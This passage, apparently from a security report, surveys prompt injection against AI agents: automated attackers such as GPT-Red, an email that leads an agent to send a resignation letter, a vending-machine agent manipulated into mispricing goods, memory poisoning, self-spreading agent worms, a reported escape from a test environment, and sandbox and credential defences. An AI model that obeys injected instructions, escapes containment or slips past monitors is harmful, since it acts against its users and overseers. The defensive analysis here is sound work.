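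Before finalising an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs through what the browser agent would do after reading it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, so when an injection fails, an outsider may see only that the agent ignored it. The internal attacker also has a record of whether the agent identified the injection as an attack or just treated the passage as irrelevant.

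According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers had produced simple failures, such as getting a model to output a particular phrase or make a single unwanted tool call. The Atlas attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in external reports.

One of its attacks used a malicious e-mail in the user's inbox, with instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the e-mail, took the instructions as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. No safeguard reliably prevented instructions in a stranger's e-mail from causing the agent to send mail in the user's name. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation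 before actions such as sending an e-mail, but its description of this case does not mention the agent asking.

OpenAI used the attack to strengthen Atlas through a response loop, which starts when the automated attacker finds a new class of successful injections. Engineers train the agent against the best available attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently work, so that it learns to ignore injected instructions and continue the user's task. They also study records of successful attacks for ways to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI can feed new techniques used by real attackers into the loop too. By the time it described the resignation case, the company had given all Atlas users a newly trained model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

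The attacker found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after this update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the new model was.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since built a stronger attacker and published figures for it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. In each round, the software picks a task for the defender, a harmful goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack, such as one search result or the body of an e-mail. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender must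 both resist the attack and complete the user's task to earn a reward, so it gains nothing by refusing every task.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks. Training against many different defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it did for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

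OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to the company's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Access to the target accounts for part of the gap. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

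GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then used its best attack on the real agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on false information that made the message appear to come from an administrator, and the agent had no effective way to check the sender. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

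The company then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One class of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red could test and revise its drafts when it attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

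The lowest of these figures is for the kind of attack OpenAI trained the model on. On harder tests, which used stronger attacks or whole types of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Errors in automatic grading account for some of the shortfall, but the model could still improve considerably against unfamiliar indirect injections.

### Whether defenders can stay ahead

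OpenAI argues that a model's developer can find attacks before outsiders do. The developer knows its own defences, can see the model's private reasoning, and can use far more computing power than most attackers. It can also train the model against each attack it finds, which protects every user at once. As models improve, so do the automated attackers built from them, and training on the attacks they find makes the next model more resistant.

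An outsider has an easier task, however, because the developer has to protect the agent against every e-mail, web page and document it might read, while an attacker needs only one text that works. Shi and colleagues consider it impossible to list all possible attacks. Outsiders also benefit from better models. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the model that writes the attacks, the success rate of their general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. Commercial models sometimes refused to write injections, and some added a warning to the target that the text was malicious. But the researchers reduced the share of failed searches that ended in such problems from 47% to 23%, mainly by changing how they presented the task.

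It is also unclear how much inside access helps an attacker. In the Gemini tests, TAP used only the target's written output, yet it usually did better than the methods that used the model's probabilities. Hofer and colleagues tested an attack that uses gradients, which are internal measurements of how each change to the text would affect the output. Replacing the gradients with random guesses worked about as well, with success rates of roughly 33% against 25%. Trying out drafts clearly helps, but any user of a public model can do that until the provider blocks them. Access to the model's private reasoning may give the developer a more lasting advantage, although neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the attacker's results with and without it.

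Hofer and colleagues also measured what an attacker with modest means can achieve. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks and other services, with 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A TAP search took about 0.6 hours to find an attack on one combination and 2.4 hours to find a general-purpose attack. The gradient-based method took 1.5 and 21.9 hours, respectively. The general-purpose TAP attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in only 4.7% of attempts, but across four separate searches they succeeded at least once in 30% of the combinations. Attacks written for a single combination had almost the same success rate per attempt, 4.5%, but succeeded at least once in only about 14% of the combinations, a difference that a defender who looked only at the average rate would miss. The general-purpose attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 in the one domain that the researchers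 had kept out of the search.

An outsider might avoid the provider's monitoring by developing attacks on an open model and using them on a commercial one. Hofer and colleagues tried this with token strings that had worked on the small Qwen3 model. The strings worked 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results suggest that an attacker would need access to the target model or at least a closely related one.

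Attack strategies seem to carry over to new models much better than exact strings do. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a system that builds a library of strategies by attacking a series of models and then applies it to a new one. With about ten queries per test case on AgentDojo, it succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that even short strings can carry over to new tasks and model families when they are learned through reinforcement learning. Its attacks succeeded 21.88% of the time against an open model trained specifically to resist injection, on which standard attack templates never succeeded. Both results weaken the case for a defender's advantage, because an outsider can learn on one model and then needs little interaction with the next.

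During training, an automated attacker that finds a successful trick may keep repeating it, a failure known as mode collapse. The defending model then learns to resist that trick but remains open to others. *PIPETTE* (2026) tries to prevent this by using rewards that steer the attacker towards a wider range of attacks, and by training the attacker and defender towards the same goal, the defender's final resistance. OpenAI's use of many defenders addresses the same problem.

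Finding an attack internally may not give the developer much of a lead over outsiders. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning at about the same time GPT-Red did. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) aims to make attacks harder and more resource-intensive, a more modest goal than staying ahead of every attacker. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

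Any advantage from inside access goes mainly to the companies that train the models. The online retailer cannot retrain its supplier's model or read the model's private reasoning. It also cannot use GPT-Red to test its own filters and permissions, because OpenAI considers it too dangerous to share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. The retailer could use PIMiner, whose code is public, but so could anyone who wants to attack the retailer's support assistant.

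## The case for assuming compromise and isolating the agent

The retailer's improved filter still let through one in 200 test attacks, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. Even if each malicious e-mail had only a 0.1% chance of redirecting an agent, at least one of 2,000 independent attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. People who would rely mainly on isolation conclude that designers should plan for the model to obey an attacker at some point. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article from the security company Sophos, recommends assuming that attackers will breach the model and limiting the damage with controls outside it.

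The controls have to be outside the agent because an attacker can manipulate any control that relies on a language model, including rules in the agent's instructions and a second model that reviews its actions. NVIDIA's red team found three techniques that reliably defeated such controls. Testers gave the agent a false but plausible context, led it step by step towards something harmful, or hid the harmful act inside ordinary work. Coding agents, for example, routinely install software packages and run tests, so a reviewing model tends to approve those commands. If an attacker has tampered with a package, the approved command runs the attacker's code.

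A firewall with no rule allowing connections to the attacker's server will block them, however persuasive the e-mail was. Anthropic distinguishes between what an agent tends to do, which training and classifiers influence, and what it is able to do, which depends on its environment.

The argument gets stronger as agents gain access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If better training halves the chance of a failure while wider access triples the possible damage, the expected loss rises by half. Isolation can also make an agent more useful, because an isolated agent can work without asking permission for every command. Companies can isolate agents with existing tools, since an agent's programs open files and network connections like any other software. Attackers have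 been testing the standard ways of restricting both since long before agents existed.

Fixed rules have a weakness of their own, however. A gap in one is open every time, to anyone who finds it.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A harness can inspect a command before running it, but if the command starts another program, the harness cannot monitor what that program does. Attackers often exploit this by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026). The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open files and connections, so a limit enforced there also covers programs the agent starts indirectly.

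A process sandbox uses the kernel to restrict a program and everything it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can by default change files only in the current project folder, and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. An injected command therefore cannot alter the user's start-up files or contact an unapproved server. It can still read most files on the computer unless someone restricts read access too.

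This sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs. The agent's own file tools, its MCP servers and its hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) run outside it, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as insufficient for fully unattended work. For that, Anthropic offers a separate runtime that puts all of Claude Code behind the same kind of boundary. If the built-in sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, so administrators also need to check this setting.

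A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. On Linux, the kernel creates this view with namespaces and uses control groups to limit how much memory and processing time the program can use. A program in a well-configured container cannot see the host's other files or use up the host's memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends these restrictions for every component that an agent can execute, with no access to credentials unless someone explicitly grants it.

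How well a container isolates an agent depends largely on its configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example of a hardened container that removes administrative powers, makes the system files read-only, cuts off the network and caps memory and the number of processes. Even this container shares the host's kernel, as a process sandbox does, so a flaw in the kernel could let malicious code escape.

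gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting a program's requests and handling most of them itself, so few reach the real kernel. Pure calculation runs at about full speed, but Anthropic warns that work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to separate the guest from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor. Firecracker, a stripped-down system of this type, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates hardware could also let an attacker out, so virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor.

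All of these methods protect the computer that hosts the agent. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandbox products for the company Pillar Security and found that every type of isolation can fail. They add that isolation does not protect what is inside the sandbox. If the retailer puts a copy of its customer database in the sandbox with the assistant, stronger isolation will not protect the customers' data from the assistant.

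### Files, network connections and secrets

Filesystem limits determine which files an agent can read or change. In a sandbox or container, the kernel enforces these limits. With a virtual machine, the host controls which of its folders the guest can access. Blocking changes outside the agent's workspace prevents an attacker from planting code in files that the computer runs automatically, and blocking reads there protects private files.

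But a compromised agent can still misuse whatever is in the workspace. Project folders often contain passwords and keys, and making a folder read-only does not stop the agent from reading them. If the agent edits a settings file, another program may later run commands from that file outside the sandbox. One precaution is to store the agent's changes in a separate layer so that a person can inspect them before applying them.

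Default-deny network access blocks every connection except those to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. A firewall or proxy outside the agent's environment enforces the list. This prevents the agent from uploading data to an attacker's server and the attacker from opening a direct connection to control the machine.

An allowlist doesn't prevent misuse of an approved site. If a company approves a code-hosting site so that its agent can download software, the agent may also be able to upload private files there. After a leak through its own service, Anthropic came to treat each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. Some proxies also check only the name of the site a program asks for, without decrypting the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a different site under an approved name.

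File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any sensitive file it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

Companies can also keep passwords and keys outside the agent's environment. The agent sends a request without a credential, and a proxy outside the boundary checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. A compromised agent then has no key to copy, but it can still use the proxy to do anything the key permits. The retailer's assistant could read every customer's record without access to the database password.

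### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's account of 25 May 2026 describes how the company combined these mechanisms in three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. The container has no access to the user's files, and its own file system lasts only for the session. A compromised agent can therefore do little damage, but the same limits restrict the work it can do. Anthropic's engineers mainly wanted to protect the company's own servers and keep customers separate from one another.

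Claude Code works on a developer's own computer, where it needs access to files, a command line and a network connection. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because developers understand shell commands and often install software from strangers. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. The agent now runs inside it largely without interruption, and permission requests fell by 84%. A privileged process outside the sandbox can still run a command without that protection, for instance if a tired user approves it.

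Claude Cowork is for general office work, and many of its users cannot read shell commands. Asking them to approve a command that deletes files would provide little protection. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that is always on and does not depend on the user's judgement. The first version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder, and credentials stayed outside it. Two of its six isolation mechanisms would still work even if the agent gained full control of the guest system.

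Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Less expert users need restrictions that would get in an expert's way. But expertise helps only if the user examines what the agent is about to do. In the phishing exercise, an Anthropic employee ran the malicious prompt.

Cowork's virtual machine originally contained the whole agent, including the loop that queries the model and carries out its tool calls. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to the rules. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some had to work with databases or other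 programs on the computer.

Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. But the move weakened the protection around other actions. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* states that file access in connected folders, web requests and local MCP servers run directly on the device, subject to permission checks in the application. If one of those checks fails, the virtual machine no longer separates the agent from the user's other files.

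By October 2026, Anthropic had moved Cowork to the cloud by default, although some existing desktop users could still run it locally. The *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers where both the agent loop and the code it executes run. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot bypass, and the sandbox's access tokens expire within hours. The agent can open local files only through the desktop app and only in folders the user has connected.

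The new design puts the loop back behind a boundary, but Anthropic now processes those local files on its own servers. The customer's endpoint security software, which watches for attacks on company computers, cannot monitor activity inside either the cloud sandbox or the earlier virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export activity records, but its engineers acknowledge that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

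### What NVIDIA's testers found and what they require

Open access to the agent was the most common of the four recurring flaws that NVIDIA's red team reported in July 2026. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but responded to any authorised user of the company network, so one employee could misuse another's access. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it no more access than the person using it has.

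The team considers arbitrary code execution the most dangerous flaw. Removing command-line access isn't enough to prevent it, because an agent that can write files may still be able to plant code that another program later runs.

Where a company enforced network limits well, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They lost time getting past output filters and restarting sessions after the agent began to refuse requests. But where the agent could access secrets, the testers could often still steal them by gradually persuading it to reveal them in its chat replies, which the network rules did not cover. NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how much slower the attacks became, so its findings do not show how much these controls help.

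The January guidance from NVIDIA, written mainly for coding agents, treats three controls as mandatory:

- block network connections to sites that nobody has approved;
- block changes to files outside the workspace;
- block changes to configuration files, wherever they are.

It recommends six more measures. Companies should block reads outside the workspace, which Claude Code's default settings largely allow. They should sandbox the entire development environment, including hooks and MCP servers, and use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel. Users should approve an exception each time it is requested. Companies should also supply only the secrets a task needs, without exposing them to the agent, and clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets do not accumulate.

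To keep these controls workable, NVIDIA proposes several tiers of rules. Company-wide bans protect the most sensitive files, and no user can override them, even by approving a dangerous action by mistake. The agent may read and change ordinary files in its workspace without asking. Administrators can allow specific exceptions that a task requires, and anything else needs the user's approval.

### Grading sandboxes

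Because companies use the word "sandbox" for very different products, buyers need a way to compare them. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, scores a product on seven layers. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains its five levels of strength:

- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the limit works only if the program inside cooperates.
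- **2:** software enforces the limit and the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- **3:** the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can reverse it once it is in place.
- **4:** the protected resource is not in the sandbox at all.

The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for each type of threat. A product addresses data theft only if its filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2:

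min(*F*, *N*, *C*) ≥ 2

Here *F*, *N* and *C* are the three scores. A perfect score on one layer cannot make up for a weak score on another. *Agent sandbox taxonomy*, a personal blog post by georgebuilds, gives the strength scores of four products. A dash means the product has no score for that layer.

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono | Leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
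| Resource limits | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| Filesystem | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Control of actions | – | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Logging and audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Three of the four fail the data theft test because of credentials. E2B runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, the strongest compute isolation of the group, but the agents can freely read the secrets stored inside.

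The project's scores for 26 products are less certain than they look because nearly all are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests, although the project provides a probe that buyers can run themselves. It also suggests combining products and taking the highest score at each layer, but this works only if the stronger product covers everything the agent does. For example, a strong sandbox for shell commands does not protect files that the agent can reach through a separate file tool.

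Even the minimum score for data theft may be too low. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The TechRadar article estimates from public information that the environment's network boundary would have scored 2. It also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen credentials.

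*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a stricter way to judge such claims. Its framework is mainly for environments in which developers test AI systems before release. It has fifteen dimensions of evidence, under which a claim about a system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that standard, a product with a high containment score deserves little trust until someone has tried to break out of it.

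### The support assistant behind a boundary

The retailer can apply most of these controls to its support assistant. It runs the harness in a new virtual machine for each batch of mail and deletes the machine afterwards. The assistant has no command line, and the only files it can see are read-only copies of the attachments in that batch. A proxy outside the machine allows connections to the model supplier, the customer database and the mail gateway, and adds the credentials for each. Only support staff can give the assistant tasks.

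Suppose an attacker still gains full control of the model and every program in the virtual machine. The attacker cannot copy the database password, upload data to an outside server or reach the retailer's payroll system, and any malicious code disappears with the machine. But the compromised assistant could still do the following:

- read every customer's record, because its database credential opens them all;
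- send those records to any e-mail address, because the mail gateway is an approved destination;
- write to customers in the retailer's name and ask for their payment details;
- leave instructions in a stored e-mail thread that a later session will read.

The isolated assistant can still use both the database and the mail tool because it needs them to do its job, so the original leak through a stranger's complaint still works.

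An egress rule at the mail gateway could reduce the risk by allowing only one reply to each incoming message, sent only to the person who wrote it. The assistant could then no longer send mail to arbitrary addresses, but an attacker who writes in as a customer would still receive a reply. Even if the gateway also limited replies to 3,000 characters, each reply could reveal the names and addresses of some 30 customers, at about 100 characters per customer. To protect other customers' records, the retailer has to restrict which records the assistant can open.

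## Limiting each agent's credentials, tools and trust in other agents

Stronger isolation cannot stop the assistant from opening every customer's record, because the database accepts its credential. The credential identifies the program making the request, but does not show whether the assistant needs that record for its current task.

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The rule is hard to apply to agents because they choose their own steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can follow it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. One answer is to set new limits for each task.

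### Authority for one task at a time

OpenAI's August 2026 guide describes how this can work. Suppose a customer, Ana, writes about a late parcel, and Tom in support asks the assistant to answer her.

The assistant first needs its own identity, separate from Tom's account. OpenAI recommends building this identity from several parts, including a list of the agent's software components and separate identifiers for the running program and the task. The database can then distinguish the assistant from Tom and from other agents.

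When Tom makes his request, the retailer's systems create a task token, a digital record that names Tom and the running assistant and states the purpose and limits of the work.

The task token does not open the database. The harness presents it to an authorisation server, the service that issues credentials, and receives a short-lived credential for one system and one kind of action. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe such credentials in terms of OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program act for someone without learning that person's password. For Ana's message, the credential might contain these fields:

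| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | The agent making the request | Support assistant |
| sub | The person it acts for | Tom |
| aud | The system that should accept the credential | Customer database |
| scope | The permitted action | Read Ana's record |
| exp | When the credential expires | In five minutes |

Ordinary OAuth scopes are often broad labels such as "read customers". *Back to the Future*, a NIST post by two of its security specialists, points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can express narrower permissions.

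Finally, the database checks the credential before it returns anything. Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving system to consider both the agent and the user. With the limits of the task added, a request *q* must pass this test:

*q* ∈ *R*(agent) ∩ *R*(user) ∩ *R*(task)

Each *R* is a set of permitted requests. The three sets contain the requests the retailer allows the assistant to make, those it allows Tom to make, and those this task requires. A request must belong to all three. Suppose Ana is an attacker who asks for another customer's record in her message. The model may follow her instruction and the harness may send the request, but the database will reject it. If the retailer has 40,000 customers, the compromised assistant can open only one of their records.

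The protection is weaker if the model fills in the record number, because an attacker who controls the model then also controls the number. Ordinary code should instead take the number from the customer's login before the model reads the message. The sender's address is weaker evidence than the login because attackers can forge it. Batches also weaken the limit. If Tom hands over 60 messages as one task, the credential may have to open 60 records, so the retailer should create a separate task and a fresh session for each message.

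Support work is easy to divide this way, but for an open-ended request such as "find out why returns are rising", someone has to translate the task into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their draft doesn't cover the method.

Short lifetimes limit the value of a stolen credential. NIST warns that companies often leave long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A credential that lasts five minutes will usually have expired by the time someone copies it from a log. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model any credentials. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, suggests having a separate component, with its own narrow rules, use the credentials, so that an attacker who controls the model does not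 also control them.

A payment credential can be narrower still. A transaction token covers one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker who steals the token for a €20 refund cannot use it to pay out €2,000.

When a task needs more access than the retailer foresaw, OpenAI advises pausing the agent and requesting a new grant. Kasselman and colleagues add that when the user clicks "allow" in the agent's own window, the authorisation server must issue a matching grant. If the click alone were enough, a compromised harness could falsely report that the user had agreed.

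### Tools that are harmless alone

Even when a credential covers only the right record, the assistant's tools determine what it can do with that record. OpenAI advises treating each tool as a grant of capability. Approving a familiar service should not mean approving everything it can do. The retailer's database connector might offer functions to search, read, change and delete records, while the assistant only needs to read them.

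OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each tool's owner, expected effect and the agents permitted to use it. A gateway can then block calls to any tool missing from the inventory, even if an agent finds it.

Reviewing tools one by one misses dangerous combinations, such as the database access and the mail tool that together made the original leak possible. OpenAI also gives the example of a command line combined with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls elsewhere. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, too many to review by hand whenever something changes. It is more practical to label each tool by its effects, such as "reads private data" or "sends data outside", and set rules for the labels. The "Rule of Two" is one such rule, which limits what a single agent may combine.

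Even a careful review of a tool can go out of date. Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools. A company can read a local tool's code and lock its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. A gateway can block newly added functions until someone reviews them, but it will not detect when a function keeps its name but changes what it does, so the company also has to limit the data the tool receives. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

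A trustworthy tool can still load untrustworthy content. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to a code-hosting site that passes every malware check and then loads a file containing a prompt injection.

### How one compromised agent affects others

Suppose the retailer divides the work among several agents. A reader agent summarises incoming messages, a refund agent pays customers, and an orchestrator assigns tasks to both. A message that compromises the reader agent may also reach the refund agent, even though the refund agent never sees customers' mail directly. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) observes that systems typically trust messages between agents and do not filter them.

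One route is through inherited permissions, because an orchestrator often lets the sub-agents it starts use its own credentials. Karthik Rampalli described the result at a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the minutes, every request appears to come from the orchestrator, so the receiving system cannot apply stricter rules to the sub-agent. If the retailer's reader works this way, instructions injected through a customer's e-mail can make it request refunds with the orchestrator's permissions.

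The remedy is to give each sub-agent its own identity and a credential for its part of the task. *When Child Inherits* (2026) proposes listing the resources each role may use in a registry and checking it before granting access. The refund agent needs payment-system access that the orchestrator should not have, so it would not work under the simpler rule that a sub-agent can never have more rights than the agent that started it. Justin Richer similarly noted at another IETF session that month that delegation often adds rights within a limited scope.

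Attackers can also exploit an agent's misplaced trust in another agent's output. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious tool result and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator, which acts on it because nothing checks messages between agents. Anthropic notes that sub-agents can also be a defence, by reading untrusted content and returning only structured facts. This defence fails if the orchestrator trusts those facts more than the original text because they came from another agent.

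The retailer should therefore trust a message from the reader no more than the least trustworthy text the reader has seen. Format checks help, such as accepting only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The refund agent's payment system should disregard a sentence saying that Tom approved a refund and look for a grant from the authorisation server, because the reader cannot write one.

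Testing each model separately can miss this kind of spread. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) examined teams of robots, each directed by a language model, in tasks such as patrolling a warehouse. The researchers compromised one robot and tracked the malicious influence through the team's internal messages. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for prompt-level security, but once the influence was inside the team, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience, and unsafe instructions continued to spread over several steps.

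### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes, and the agent reads it back after the original message is gone. Anthropic lists several places where this can happen, including a product's memory feature, project instruction files, and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state. If several agents share the same notes, one poisoned entry can affect them all.

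The attacker needs three things to happen. The agent must save the entry, retrieve it during a later task, and act on it:

*P*(harm) = *P*(saved) × *P*(retrieved | saved) × *P*(acted on | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured these stages. In tests on the public assistants, the attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. In separate tests involving agent actions, the systems retrieved the memory 94–98% of the time when the later task was close to the attacker's goal, but only 13–18% of the time when it was not. The whole chain succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 0–5% of unrelated ones. The attack is therefore much more likely to succeed when the attacker can guess what the agent will be doing later, which is easy with a support assistant.

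An agent with poisoned memory can appear to work normally. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, which answered 91–97% of questions correctly when their memory was clean. Poisoned entries shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55–67% of cases. Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than those typed by users.

Some earlier results may overstate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. MINJA's developers reported getting their entries into memory over 95% of the time and reaching their goal over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions. Filters did not stop the attack because the attacker's prompts contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context.

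*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison spread in all five memory systems it tested, but the extent varied widely with the design of the memory. Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session instead of storing the session verbatim. Attackers got their entries into it about 61% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the extraction may lose part of the malicious text.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Anthropic expects to need classifiers that inspect stored context when a session starts. OpenAI wants companies to isolate and review persistent context and prevent it from redirecting sensitive actions. The retailer could keep a separate memory for each customer, record the source of every entry and delete entries after a set time. A note in Ana's file could then mislead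 the assistant only about Ana. Most importantly, no stored note should grant permission. If a note says that refunds for Ana need no approval, the payment system should still require it.

### Attacks that copy themselves

Some attacks make an agent pass the same malicious text to other agents, which then pass it on. Lee and Tiwari first demonstrated this between language-model agents in 2024. Researchers have since tested it on software that people use.

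*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the results of AgentWorm, in which Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an agent framework with file tools, a command line and access to messaging services. They ran 2,250 trials on an unmodified copy in an isolated test network, using five different models. A single message led an agent to write the attack into its start-up configuration, carry it out after a restart and send it to agents it had not encountered before.

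The full sequence succeeded in 63% of trials, and in 82% when the attack arrived in a malicious skill (a package of instructions that users install). Once the attack was in the start-up file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Attacks sent as links or skills travelled more than four steps on average, in tests that stopped at five. Attacks that relied on agents repeating the text travelled three steps on average, because the wording degraded.

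Some safeguards worked much better than others. At best, warnings in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. An attacker who tried twice would still succeed about 60% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A filter on commands could stop the immediate harm, but the agent still stored the attack and passed it on, and the attack could cause harm later if someone widened the agent's permissions. None of the safeguards blocked changes to configuration files, although NVIDIA treats such a block as mandatory.

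Limiting contact between agents can also stop an outbreak. As with a disease, the attack keeps growing only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average:

*c* × *p* > 1

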